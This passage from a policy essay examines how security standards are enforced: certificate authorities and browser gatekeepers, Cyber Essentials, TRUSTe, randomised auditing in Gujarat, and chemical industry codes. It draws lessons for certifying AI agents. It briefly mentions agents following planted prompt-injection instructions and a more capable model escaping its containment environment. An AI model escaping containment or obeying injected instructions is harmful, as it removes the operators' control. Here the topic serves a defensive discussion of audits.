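Most other harm from agents is much harder to count than card fraud. A cardholder notices a strange charge and disputes it, and the network can add up the losses every month. When an agent copies a private file, the owner may never find out, and the loss may have no obvious price. Hugging Face detected its intruders but at first couldn't tell whose agents they were, so it wouldn't have known whom to bill under a liability rule.

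The chip was also proven by 2015, after years of use in Europe, and a merchant who bought a reader no longer had to worry about the new rule. Deployers can narrow an agent's permissions, but they can't buy a model that never follows a planted instruction. If the labs shifted all losses from prompt injection to deployers today, deployers would have good reason to limit what their agents can do, but the labs would have less reason to fix the models.

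## Why did the rules for website certificates improve, and who enforced them?

Banks were reluctant to enforce the card standard against their own customers. Website certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the right site, have had tougher enforcers. Browser makers can stop accepting an issuer's certificates, and they have done so repeatedly since 2011. Over the same period the rules became stricter and issuers made far fewer mistakes, although it is hard to tell how much the threat of rejection contributed.

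### How a browser decides to trust a website

When a customer visits the furniture maker's online shop, the browser has to check that the computer that answers belongs to the furniture maker and not to somebody who has intercepted the connection. For this it relies on a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a web address and vouches for them.

1. The furniture maker asks an authority for a certificate. The authority checks that the furniture maker controls the address, for example by asking it to put a particular file on the site.
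2. The authority issues the certificate, a small file that links the address to the site's public key, and signs it digitally.
3. When the customer visits, the site sends the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
4. The browser checks the address, the expiry date and the signature. The signature must lead back to an authority on a list of trusted ones, which comes with the browser or the device.
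5. If a check fails, the browser shows a warning page instead of the shop.

The system is weak because almost any authority on the list can vouch for almost any website. *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 400 organisations controlled trusted signing certificates in 2013. The furniture maker can't protect itself by choosing a careful authority, because a careless one it has never dealt with could give a thief a working certificate for its shop.

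### A forum without powers

Certificate authorities and browser makers write the rules together in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group. Its Baseline Requirements, first adopted in 2011, cover how an authority must check an applicant, what a certificate must contain, how long it may last and when the authority must revoke it. In some cases, the authority must revoke it within 24 hours.

A change to the rules needs two-thirds of the votes cast by certificate issuers and more than half of those cast by browser makers and other "certificate consumers", so either group can block a change the other wants.

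Under its bylaws, the CA/Browser Forum has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". Browser makers enforce the rules. Each decides which certificate authorities its software trusts, requires them to follow the Baseline Requirements and submit regular audits, and can add stricter rules. This makes each browser maker a gatekeeper, a company that controls access others need and can refuse it to those who break a rule.

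### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. Attackers were in its network by 17 June 2011, according to *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), an interim report by the security firm Fox-IT. On 19 July, DigiNotar noticed 128 false certificates and revoked them. It found more over the following days but didn't tell the browser makers. It also missed a false certificate for Google's websites, and its own records didn't contain that certificate.

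A user in Iran exposed that certificate in late August by posting on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. By then, about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, had encountered the false certificate, so the attackers may have read those users' email. Prins counted 531 false certificates in all. One weak password gave access to every certificate server, and the servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software, even though an outside firm regularly tested and audited DigiNotar's security.

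Within days, Mozilla removed DigiNotar completely from its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had not notified Mozilla, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were using them. Earlier that year, another authority, Comodo, had reported false certificates immediately, and Mozilla had blocked only those certificates.

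The Dutch government at first asked Mozilla to keep trusting the certificates that DigiNotar issued for it, but after an audit it withdrew its assurance that they were safe. The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's registration from 14 September, about two weeks after the browsers acted (*Besluit beëindiging registratie certificatiedienstverlener*, 2011). A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, according to its parent company, VASCO (2011).

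Symantec, a far larger authority, admitted in 2015 that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domains' owners, including Google. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reported that Google had then found several more using public logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found 164 more certificates for other people's domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

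In January 2017, someone posting on a public Mozilla forum pointed out another batch of suspicious certificates. Google found that Symantec had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates without proper supervision, and the number of suspect certificates grew from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec "strongly" objected to Google's plans, according to CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017), but later agreed to sell the business to a competitor, DigiCert. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual removal of trust in Symantec's certificates that would end in October 2018, 19 months after Google first proposed one. Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in early 2015, so an immediate ban would have broken a large part of the web.

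Google announced in 2024 that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November, although no break-in at Entrust had been reported. Certificates already in use would work until they expired. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve, all visible in public incident reports. Apple and Mozilla set similar cut-off dates later in November, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates*. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) wrote on Entrust's behalf that the company was disappointed but understood "what led us here". Entrust's customers had to get their next certificates from an authority that Chrome still trusted.

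In all three cases, the browser makers objected both to the authority's failures and to how it had handled them. This gives authorities an incentive to report mistakes early, and SAFE's draft for agents mostly lacks such an incentive. Symantec's size gave it more time, but browser makers still stopped trusting its certificates.

### How public logs expose violations

The logs that Google searched in 2015 belong to a system called Certificate Transparency. Authorities submit certificates to independent public logs that accept new entries but don't allow anyone to alter or delete old ones. Each log returns a signed timestamp as proof. Chrome rejects a new certificate without that proof, so a thief who wants a certificate to work in Chrome has to let it appear in public. The furniture maker can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

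Gasser and colleagues (2018) note that the system can help detect attacks much faster, though it isn't designed to prevent them. Coverage now appears nearly complete. According to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024), it is safe to assume that any certificate a browser encounters is in at least one log.

The logs' timestamps also make sanctions harder to evade. Chrome and Firefox had earlier removed two authorities, WoSign and StartCom, for backdating certificates to get around a ban on an outdated signing method. When Chrome sanctioned Entrust, it used these timestamps to decide which certificates were too new to trust, so Entrust couldn't have avoided the sanction by backdating them.

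### Fewer errors, mostly at the large authorities

Certificates are public, so researchers can measure compliance directly instead of relying on surveys or auditors. Kumar and colleagues turned the Baseline Requirements and a related technical standard into 220 automated checks and ran them on 240 million certificates, applying each rule only to certificates issued after it took effect.

| Year | Certificates | With errors | Error rate |
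|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

The error rate fell for two reasons. Up to 2015, the number of faulty certificates fell by 88% while the total tripled, so authorities were making fewer mistakes. After that, the number of faulty certificates fell by only about a third, while the total grew almost fifteenfold. Most of the later improvement in the rate therefore came from the growth of a few careful issuers. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates automatically, had made errors in 13 of its 37 million certificates that were valid in July 2017.

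GoDaddy accounted for more than a quarter of the faulty certificates still valid at that time, nearly all because it had left out one required field in late 2012 and early 2013. Symantec came second. Many small authorities also did badly. Nearly half of the organisations had errors in at least 10% of their certificates, and 18 had errors in every one. The food company Nestlé left the same policy statement out of all 968 of its certificates. Some of these figures are a little uncertain, because an erratum to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* reports that bugs had led the researchers to list several authorities wrongly.

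Among the 16 largest certificate issuers, those with higher error rates were more likely to lose browsers' trust, with a correlation of 0.71. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because all the issuers that lost trust belonged to just two parent companies. The small issuers with the worst records got little attention on the main public forum, even though most of them could issue certificates for nearly any website.

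The automated checks also can't detect whether an authority verified the applicant. Symantec's most serious failures were failures to do this, and a well-made false certificate from DigiNotar could have passed every check. The study therefore measured how carefully authorities followed the rules more than it measured security.

It also cannot isolate the effect of enforcement, because there was no comparable group of authorities that browsers left alone. Most of the drop in faulty certificates came before the browser makers acted against WoSign or Symantec, but after the first Baseline Requirements and the collapse of DigiNotar, which must have worried other authorities. Public logs also began in 2013.

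### The dispute over certificate lifetimes

The limit on how long a certificate may last is a better test of whether the standard changed anything, because members' votes show what they would have accepted without pressure.

Long lifetimes are risky because a certificate can become wrong before it expires. If the furniture maker buys a web address second-hand, the previous owner may still hold a valid certificate for it. The authority can revoke that certificate, but browsers' checks for revocation are unreliable, whereas an expiry date always works. In 2019 an authority could reuse a check of who controlled an address for up to 825 days, then issue a certificate that lasted another 825. A mistaken check could therefore affect certificates for up to 1,650 days, or about four and a half years.

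| Vote | Proposed maximum | Issuers (yes–no) | Browser side (yes–no) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | A large cut from 39 months | 1–24 | 2–2 | Failed |
| March 2017 | 825 days | At least two-thirds in favour | Majority in favour | Passed |
| September 2019 | About one year | 11–20 | 7–0 | Failed |
| April 2025 | 47 days by March 2029 | 25–0 | 4–0 | Passed |

The first two votes fit the law of the least ambitious program. Issuers overwhelmingly rejected CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017), and weeks later members passed a milder limit of 825 days in CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017). According to the second ballot's text, the earlier vote had shown a consensus for 825 days, and the new ballot "reflects that consensus".

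The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), proposed by Google, would have limited certificate lifetimes to about a year. Every voter on the browser side supported it, but it won only 35% of the issuers' votes and failed. Five months later, Apple announced at a Forum meeting that it would impose a 398-day limit alone, according to Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020). From 1 September 2020, Apple's devices would reject any new certificate that lasted longer.

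Few websites would accept losing every visitor with an iPhone, so in practice the limit applied to the whole public web. By 2025 it was in the Baseline Requirements too. The Forum had codified existing practice, but Apple had forced that practice on the issuers. Most of them, twenty in all, had voted to keep the longer limit shortly before Apple acted, so it's reasonable to credit Apple with most of the change.

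Then in April 2025 no issuer opposed a much deeper cut to certificate lifetimes, which Apple had also proposed. At least six issuers that had voted no in 2019 now voted yes, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) describes the value of shorter lifetimes as "largely the same" as in the earlier ballots, so new arguments can't explain the change. Issuers had probably learned that browser makers could impose the limit anyway. The new schedule also gave them four years to prepare, and shorter lifetimes needn't cost them money. The issuer SSL.com, for example, tells customers in *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* that their annual billing won't change.

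The maximum lifetime of a certificate has been 200 days since 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027, according to Hicks in *47 day certificates*. By 2029, certificate authorities will be able to reuse a check of who controls an address for only ten days, so a mistaken check could affect certificates for at most 57 days instead of 1,650.

Five issuers abstained from the 2025 ballot. One of them, TWCA, agreed that shorter lifetimes reduce risk but called the last step, from 100 days to 47, "too drastic", in a statement quoted in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. It argued that nobody could show users how much risk would remain at 100 days. Shorter lifetimes clearly limit how long a bad certificate can do harm, but the objection is fair because the ballot includes no estimate of how many attacks the change would prevent.

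### Too much power for browser makers?

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla were the only members that voted on the browser side in 2025. After Mozilla removed DigiNotar, a reader commenting on its announcement complained that Mozilla had acted as "Judge, Jury and Executioner", without due process and at the expense of DigiNotar's innocent customers. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that no certificate authority has a right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

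Veditz was right that DigiNotar's failure put far more people at risk than its removal did. But the point about choice is weaker than it sounds, because a website can't choose its visitors' browsers, and sometimes the visitors can't really choose either. Google said in its Entrust announcement that Apple's policies prevent Chrome from using its own list of authorities on iPhones. An iPhone user who switches to Chrome is therefore still subject to Apple's decisions about which authorities to trust.

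Browser makers also decide how open to be. Google published its Symantec proposal, took objections and changed the plan, but Google noted at the time that neither Microsoft nor Apple announced such decisions in advance. Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, had to ask Apple to confirm publicly that longer certificates would break its policy, because Apple's announcement didn't make this clear. Google also has a conflict of interest because it runs its own certificate authority. The public evidence in the Symantec and Entrust cases made it hard to argue convincingly that Google removed them out of self-interest. Without such evidence, a gatekeeper's rivals would have good reason to distrust its decisions.

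### Who could be the gatekeeper for agents?

Browser makers could enforce the certificate rules because their interests differed from those of the certificate authorities, outsiders could see violations, and a website could replace a banned authority's certificate with one from another authority. No company is obviously in the same position for AI agents.

Cloud providers may have the strongest sanction, because most agents can't run without rented computers. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon also build AI models, and a frontier lab may be among a provider's largest customers. A provider might cut off a furniture maker whose agent was attacking other companies, but it seems much less likely to cut off a lab. The lab's customers also couldn't switch models as easily as a website switches certificates.

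App stores already review software and remove what breaks their rules, so Apple and Google could set conditions for agents on phones. But the furniture maker's agent runs on a server, so no app store would review it.

A registry of approved tools would work most like a browser's list. An agent's harness could refuse any tool that wasn't in the registry, and removing the hijacked currency converter would protect every agent that used the registry. But this would police toolmakers, not agents that misuse genuine tools.

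Large customers have the best incentives to enforce standards, because they suffer when an agent they have bought goes wrong. A bank or a government department could refuse to buy agents that had failed an independent test. But if each buyer kept its findings private, a vendor that lost one contract could keep selling to everyone else. Customers also have little influence over a lab's internal experiments.

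For agents, public evidence may be even harder to arrange than a gatekeeper. A site already sends its certificate to every visitor, so publishing it reveals little that was secret. Checking certificates is also fast, and Kumar and colleagues' software could check 327,000 an hour on one processor core. An agent's records, however, contain private information such as invoices, emails and customers' details. A public log could safely list who operates an agent, which model it uses and who last tested it, but an outsider couldn't tell from this whether the agent had permissions it didn't need.

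Some rules need no public log because the company that controls access can check compliance at each connection, as Apple's devices do with certificate expiry dates. A large bank, for example, could refuse any agent's login token more than an hour old. Companies that build agents would then have to issue short-lived tokens to keep their customers, even if they had voted against the idea in a standards group.

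## Does holding a security certificate mean being more secure?

A bank can check the age of an agent's login token, but it can't see how carefully the company behind the agent handles passwords or software updates. So it usually asks for a certificate or an auditor's report. These documents are some evidence of good security, because the measures that the better schemes require stop common attacks. It is much less clear how far certification itself reduces breaches. One of the best-known seals on the early web went disproportionately to untrustworthy sites.

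### What three common schemes certify

ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security. The company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks and chooses its controls. It also explains why it left out any control on the standard's list. An auditor then checks that it followed this process. The furniture maker could record the risk that its agent has all the access Maria's login gives, decide to accept that risk, and in principle still get its certificate.

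SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Promise Legal's *SOC 2 Compliance Roadmap for Startups (2025)* describes it as a security audit standard for service organisations, such as companies that sell software over the internet. The company selects controls to meet the institute's general criteria, and an accountant gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a past period, often six or twelve months. Two companies can have equally favourable reports and very different controls, so a customer needs to read the report to find out which controls a company has.

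Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, is much more specific. It requires measures in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a company fills in a questionnaire, a board member signs it and an assessor reviews it. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. Companies have to renew every year.

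A formal standards body publishes ISO 27001 and a government runs Cyber Essentials, so neither is a consortium standard. They are still useful evidence on certification, because certifying AI agents would involve the same problems with assessors and applicants.

### The Lancaster tests

*Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), a government-funded study from Lancaster University, tested whether the Cyber Essentials controls would stop known attacks. The researchers picked 200 software flaws at random from public lists for 2013 and 2014. They interviewed four small or medium-sized firms, including a finance company and a web developer, and modelled the firms' networks on paper. They then judged whether an attacker could still exploit each flaw if the firm had all five kinds of control.

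| Effect of the controls | All 200 flaws | The 137 flaws that applied to at least one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 131 (65.5%) | 95 (69.3%) |
| Partly mitigated | 61 (30.5%) | 40 (29.2%) |
| Not mitigated | 8 (4%) | 2 (1.5%) |

A later government-commissioned evaluation of the scheme, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), states that the controls mitigated 99% of the 200 flaws. That is too generous, because the 99% covers only flaws that applied to the four firms and includes flaws that were only partly mitigated. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, reports that for 38 of the 40 partly mitigated flaws, a firm would have stayed exposed until the software's maker released a fix.

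The baseline was also a firm with none of the controls, and on that assumption every attack succeeded. Few real firms have no controls at all. In a 2023 government survey cited by DSIT, 20% of British businesses reported following the controls in all five areas, far more than held a certificate. Certification adds much less security for a firm that already follows the controls.

The researchers didn't attack any real networks, because small firms rarely have a separate system for testing. They also left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks, and assumed that firms applied the controls almost perfectly. Their results are good evidence that the government chose sensible measures against common remote attacks, but they don't show whether certified firms keep those measures working.

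Software updates helped against the most flaws and access control against the fewest. For agents, the order is probably reversed, because no update reliably stops prompt injection.

### Fewer insurance claims

For the government's evaluation, consultants surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a Cyber Essentials certificate and 516 that never had. Among the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, but this is only their opinion. The two groups also weren't closely matched. Certification bodies passed the survey on to their customers, while only 6% of the uncertified organisations the consultants phoned took part.

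The certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. If so, certification mostly codified what they did. DSIT suspects the holders were overconfident, since some firms said in interviews that the process had exposed weaknesses they hadn't noticed. Marl International, which makes LED lighting, found from the questionnaire that it already met about 90% of the requirements. The outside assessment for Cyber Essentials Plus then found faults that the company could fix. This is one company in a case study meant to showcase success, but the result is what one would expect if testing finds more than self-assessment does.

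The government's preferred evidence is insurance claims data. The evaluation cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later put the figure at 92%, using data from the company that provides the free insurance that comes with the certificate. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, quoted the 92% figure and concluded, "In short, Cyber Essentials is working."

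The figure has the usual selection problem, and the way the insurance is sold may make it worse. A small certified firm can get £25,000 of cover free by opting in, whereas an uncertified firm presumably has to buy the policy, and firms that expect trouble are more likely to do that. Some certified firms also have a better policy elsewhere and may claim on that one instead. Both effects would reduce claims from the certified group even if certification prevented no attacks.

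The insurer could produce a better estimate by applying difference-in-differences to its claims data. Until then, the Israeli study of basic precautions is probably a better guide, though it may also overstate the benefit.

In February 2024, 31,294 organisations held a certificate under the scheme, fewer than 1% of those eligible. About 31% of large businesses had one, but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. When asked for their main reason for first getting certified, 35% of holders named a contract requirement, 17% a customer's requirement and only 16% better security. The scheme probably improves security most at firms that certify because a contract forces them to, since they are less likely to have been careful already.

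### ISO 27001 firms

There is little direct evidence on whether firms certified to ISO 27001 have fewer breaches. The government's survey included 53 organisations with ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The group also excludes firms that hold both certificates, and those firms may be more thorough.

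Still, the result makes sense for a certificate that covers a process. A company can have a risk register, a security committee and a yearly review but be months behind on its updates. The drop in injuries at workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001 suggests that process certificates can work, but injuries are much easier to notice and count than stolen data.

### A seal that attracted the wrong sites

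TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he served on. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to sites with single-use email addresses to measure the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs sites offered and looked for spyware. By this measure, 5.4% of sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for the sites' popularity and type.

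A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal (1.7 per 1,000). Among untrustworthy sites, 50 of 13,198 had it (3.8 per 1,000), so seeing the seal should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious of the site.

When customers can't tell good sellers from bad ones, the bad ones often have the most to gain from looking good, a problem economists call adverse selection. If a seal is easy to get, a site that plans to flood its visitors with junk mail may have more reason to get one than a shop that already has a strong reputation.

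TRUSTe made its certificates easy to get by relying mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It also had little financial reason to be strict, because a certifier that charges for each certificate earns nothing from a rejection, as Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* points out. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

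TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because a seal can attract bad sites and make each of them a little better, yet still leave them worse than uncertified sites. Edelman's comparison shows that the seal was a poor guide for visitors, but it can't measure how much certification improved the sites. His test also differed from TRUSTe's rules, which most visitors probably didn't know allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week.

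The share of untrustworthy sites among the seal's holders rose over time, from none of the 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006, judging by SiteAdvisor's later tests. Edelman suggests that the good reputation of the early members helped later, worse ones. The first companies to get a certificate for their agents will probably be careful too, so early results may make a scheme look better than it is.

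A stricter privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, did better, with only three untrustworthy sites among 287, though the difference isn't statistically significant. The strictness also limited how many sites were certified. BBBOnLine had issued just 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

### When the company picks its own auditor

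Like TRUSTe, most auditors depend on fees from the companies they judge. The card security assessors had this conflict of interest, and the auditors that the frontier labs have promised to hire will have it too. The best evidence on how to reduce it comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors, and no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even with these safeguards, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that could cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

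Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly placed about half of the plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
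- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the engineers' readings.

Auditors under the old system had learned to report numbers just inside the legal limit. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Group | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

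Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the particle limit, but repeat readings showed that 59% were. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all the pollutants. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new ones. So the improvement came from better incentives rather than more honest auditors.

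The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. Random assignment alone might achieve little if a plant could still bribe its auditor and nobody repeated the readings. The regulator was convinced enough to approve the changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

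### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, a dispute about the start-up Delve raised similar doubts about security audits. Delve sold software that helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates quickly. An anonymous group of former customers accused it of fabricating evidence. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the group also accused it of sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks.

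DeepDelver based its allegations on a leaked internal spreadsheet and leaked reports. Its main claim, as summarised by Corporate Compliance Insights, is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, with the same grammatical errors. The group also alleges that draft reports contained test procedures and conclusions written in advance. According to its post, *Delve*, the company also hosted public pages listing security measures that its customers had never put in place.

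WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that Delve's chief executive responded by calling the source a hacker rather than a whistleblower, that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, and that a class action followed. Calling the source a hacker addresses how the documents got out, but it doesn't show that the audits were genuine. The accusations are still allegations, though, and similar wording is weak evidence by itself because auditors reuse standard text. Conclusions written before the tests would be far more serious.

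It is hard to know how common such problems are. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the whole market to the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, but RISCPoint works in this field and may gain from doubts about its rivals. It seems clear that a customer who only asked whether a vendor had a SOC 2 report would not have noticed anything wrong. IANS warns that if the certificates were flawed, the companies that relied on them may be the ones facing liability.

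### Independent auditors for agents

A certification scheme for AI agents could copy most of the Gujarat rules. Every deployer could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and the scheme could assign the auditor. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the attack tests a few days later. If the auditor reported that 2 of 100 planted instructions had worked and the second team got 12 of 100 to work, the scheme would have good reason to investigate the auditor. Officials could also watch for scores that cluster just inside the pass mark, as the pollution readings did.

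The same system would be harder to apply to the frontier labs because there are only a few of them and not many auditors have the skills to test their models. Random assignment would mean choosing from a short list of auditors, though paying them centrally and repeating tests would still help. Somebody would also have to act on a truthful report. Plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could shut off their power, but a lab with a bad audit might lose nothing unless its customers or a government responded.

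### When the model changes

A yearly certificate suits a firewall better than an agent. Suppose the furniture maker's agent passes its attack tests on 1 January, and the company switches to a new model on 1 May and again on 1 September. With yearly tests, the agent would run on an untested model for eight months of the year. Testing every three months, as AIUC-1 requires, would reduce that to three months, because the company would test the new models on 1 July and 1 October. To avoid any untested period, the company would have to test the agent at each change.

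Some of the original findings would still hold if the agent's model were replaced. The agent would still have its own account, the bank would still refuse to let it add a payee, and the logs would still record its tool calls. But the rate at which it follows planted instructions could rise or fall sharply. So an agent certificate should probably have two parts. The findings on accounts and permissions would be valid for a year, and the findings on behaviour would expire when the model changes.

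A better model may escape from an environment that contained the old one, even if nobody has changed the environment. A test with a weaker model might not have revealed the flaws that OpenAI's agents found in the package server. An auditor should therefore repeat containment tests when a new model is much better at finding software flaws.

Deployers may not know when the model has changed, because a developer can update it without changing the product name. The certificate should name the exact version of the model, along with the agent's tools and permissions, and the developer should have to announce changes. A signed record like TRACE's could show which model ran.

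But if every change of model suspended the certificate, the furniture maker might keep an old model to avoid paying for new tests, even if a new one resisted prompt injection better. One compromise would be to allow the new model immediately but have a person approve every payment until the agent passes the tests again.

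## When do voluntary industry codes change behaviour?

Auditing an agent every time its model changes would be expensive. Peer pressure within an industry is a cheaper way to make members keep to a standard, and three industries have tried it after a disaster or under a shared threat. Chemical companies that joined their industry's code cut pollution no faster than other companies, though they may have had fewer accidents. Nuclear operators improved a great deal, but they had a regulator that could close their plants. Internet network operators that joined a code on secure routing follow it better than others do, but careful operators may have been more likely to join.

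### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The main US chemical trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, later created a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members ratified it in October 1989.

The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One practice was the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", by an amount that each company chose. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could comply with this by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed themselves every year and sent the results to the association. A board member described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

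In 1992, campaigners phoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the code required the plants to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic emissions that US law requires. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. The firms that joined the voluntary code tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same business.

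Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the code didn't speed up improvement than that the code slowed it. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have advertised large cuts that the code had not caused.

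Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that firms chose whether to join. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has less left to do to meet the code and is more likely to join, but the pressure shouldn't directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana. Researchers can use such outside influences, called instrumental variables, to separate the effect of membership from differences between firms that join and firms that don't. The method would give misleading results if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant as well.

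Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the code. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel more than three years of progress. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, but neither this study nor their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found that membership reduced pollution on average. The draft covered fewer plants and found increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee in some versions of the analysis and no significant change in others.

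Joining an environmental code could increase pollution. King and Lenox suggest that membership can work as a "smoke screen". When every member can point to the same code, outsiders find it harder to identify the worst polluters, who then face less pressure to improve.

Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, examined how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies in the same line of business. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm cut the others' share prices by about 0.3%. The loss rose to 1.1% after Bhopal and became negligible once the code existed. Barnett and King also tested whether the effect had faded gradually, as it might have if investors had simply calmed down with time, and found no significant sign of this. Members had offered thousands of plant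 tours, and the association had spent millions on advertising.

The code's record is better on accidents than on pollution, probably because an explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while neighbours bear most of the harm from its emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69.3%. A second method, which matched similar plants, gave an estimate of only 0.66. The benefit may have been temporary. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents, perhaps because other firms had caught up.

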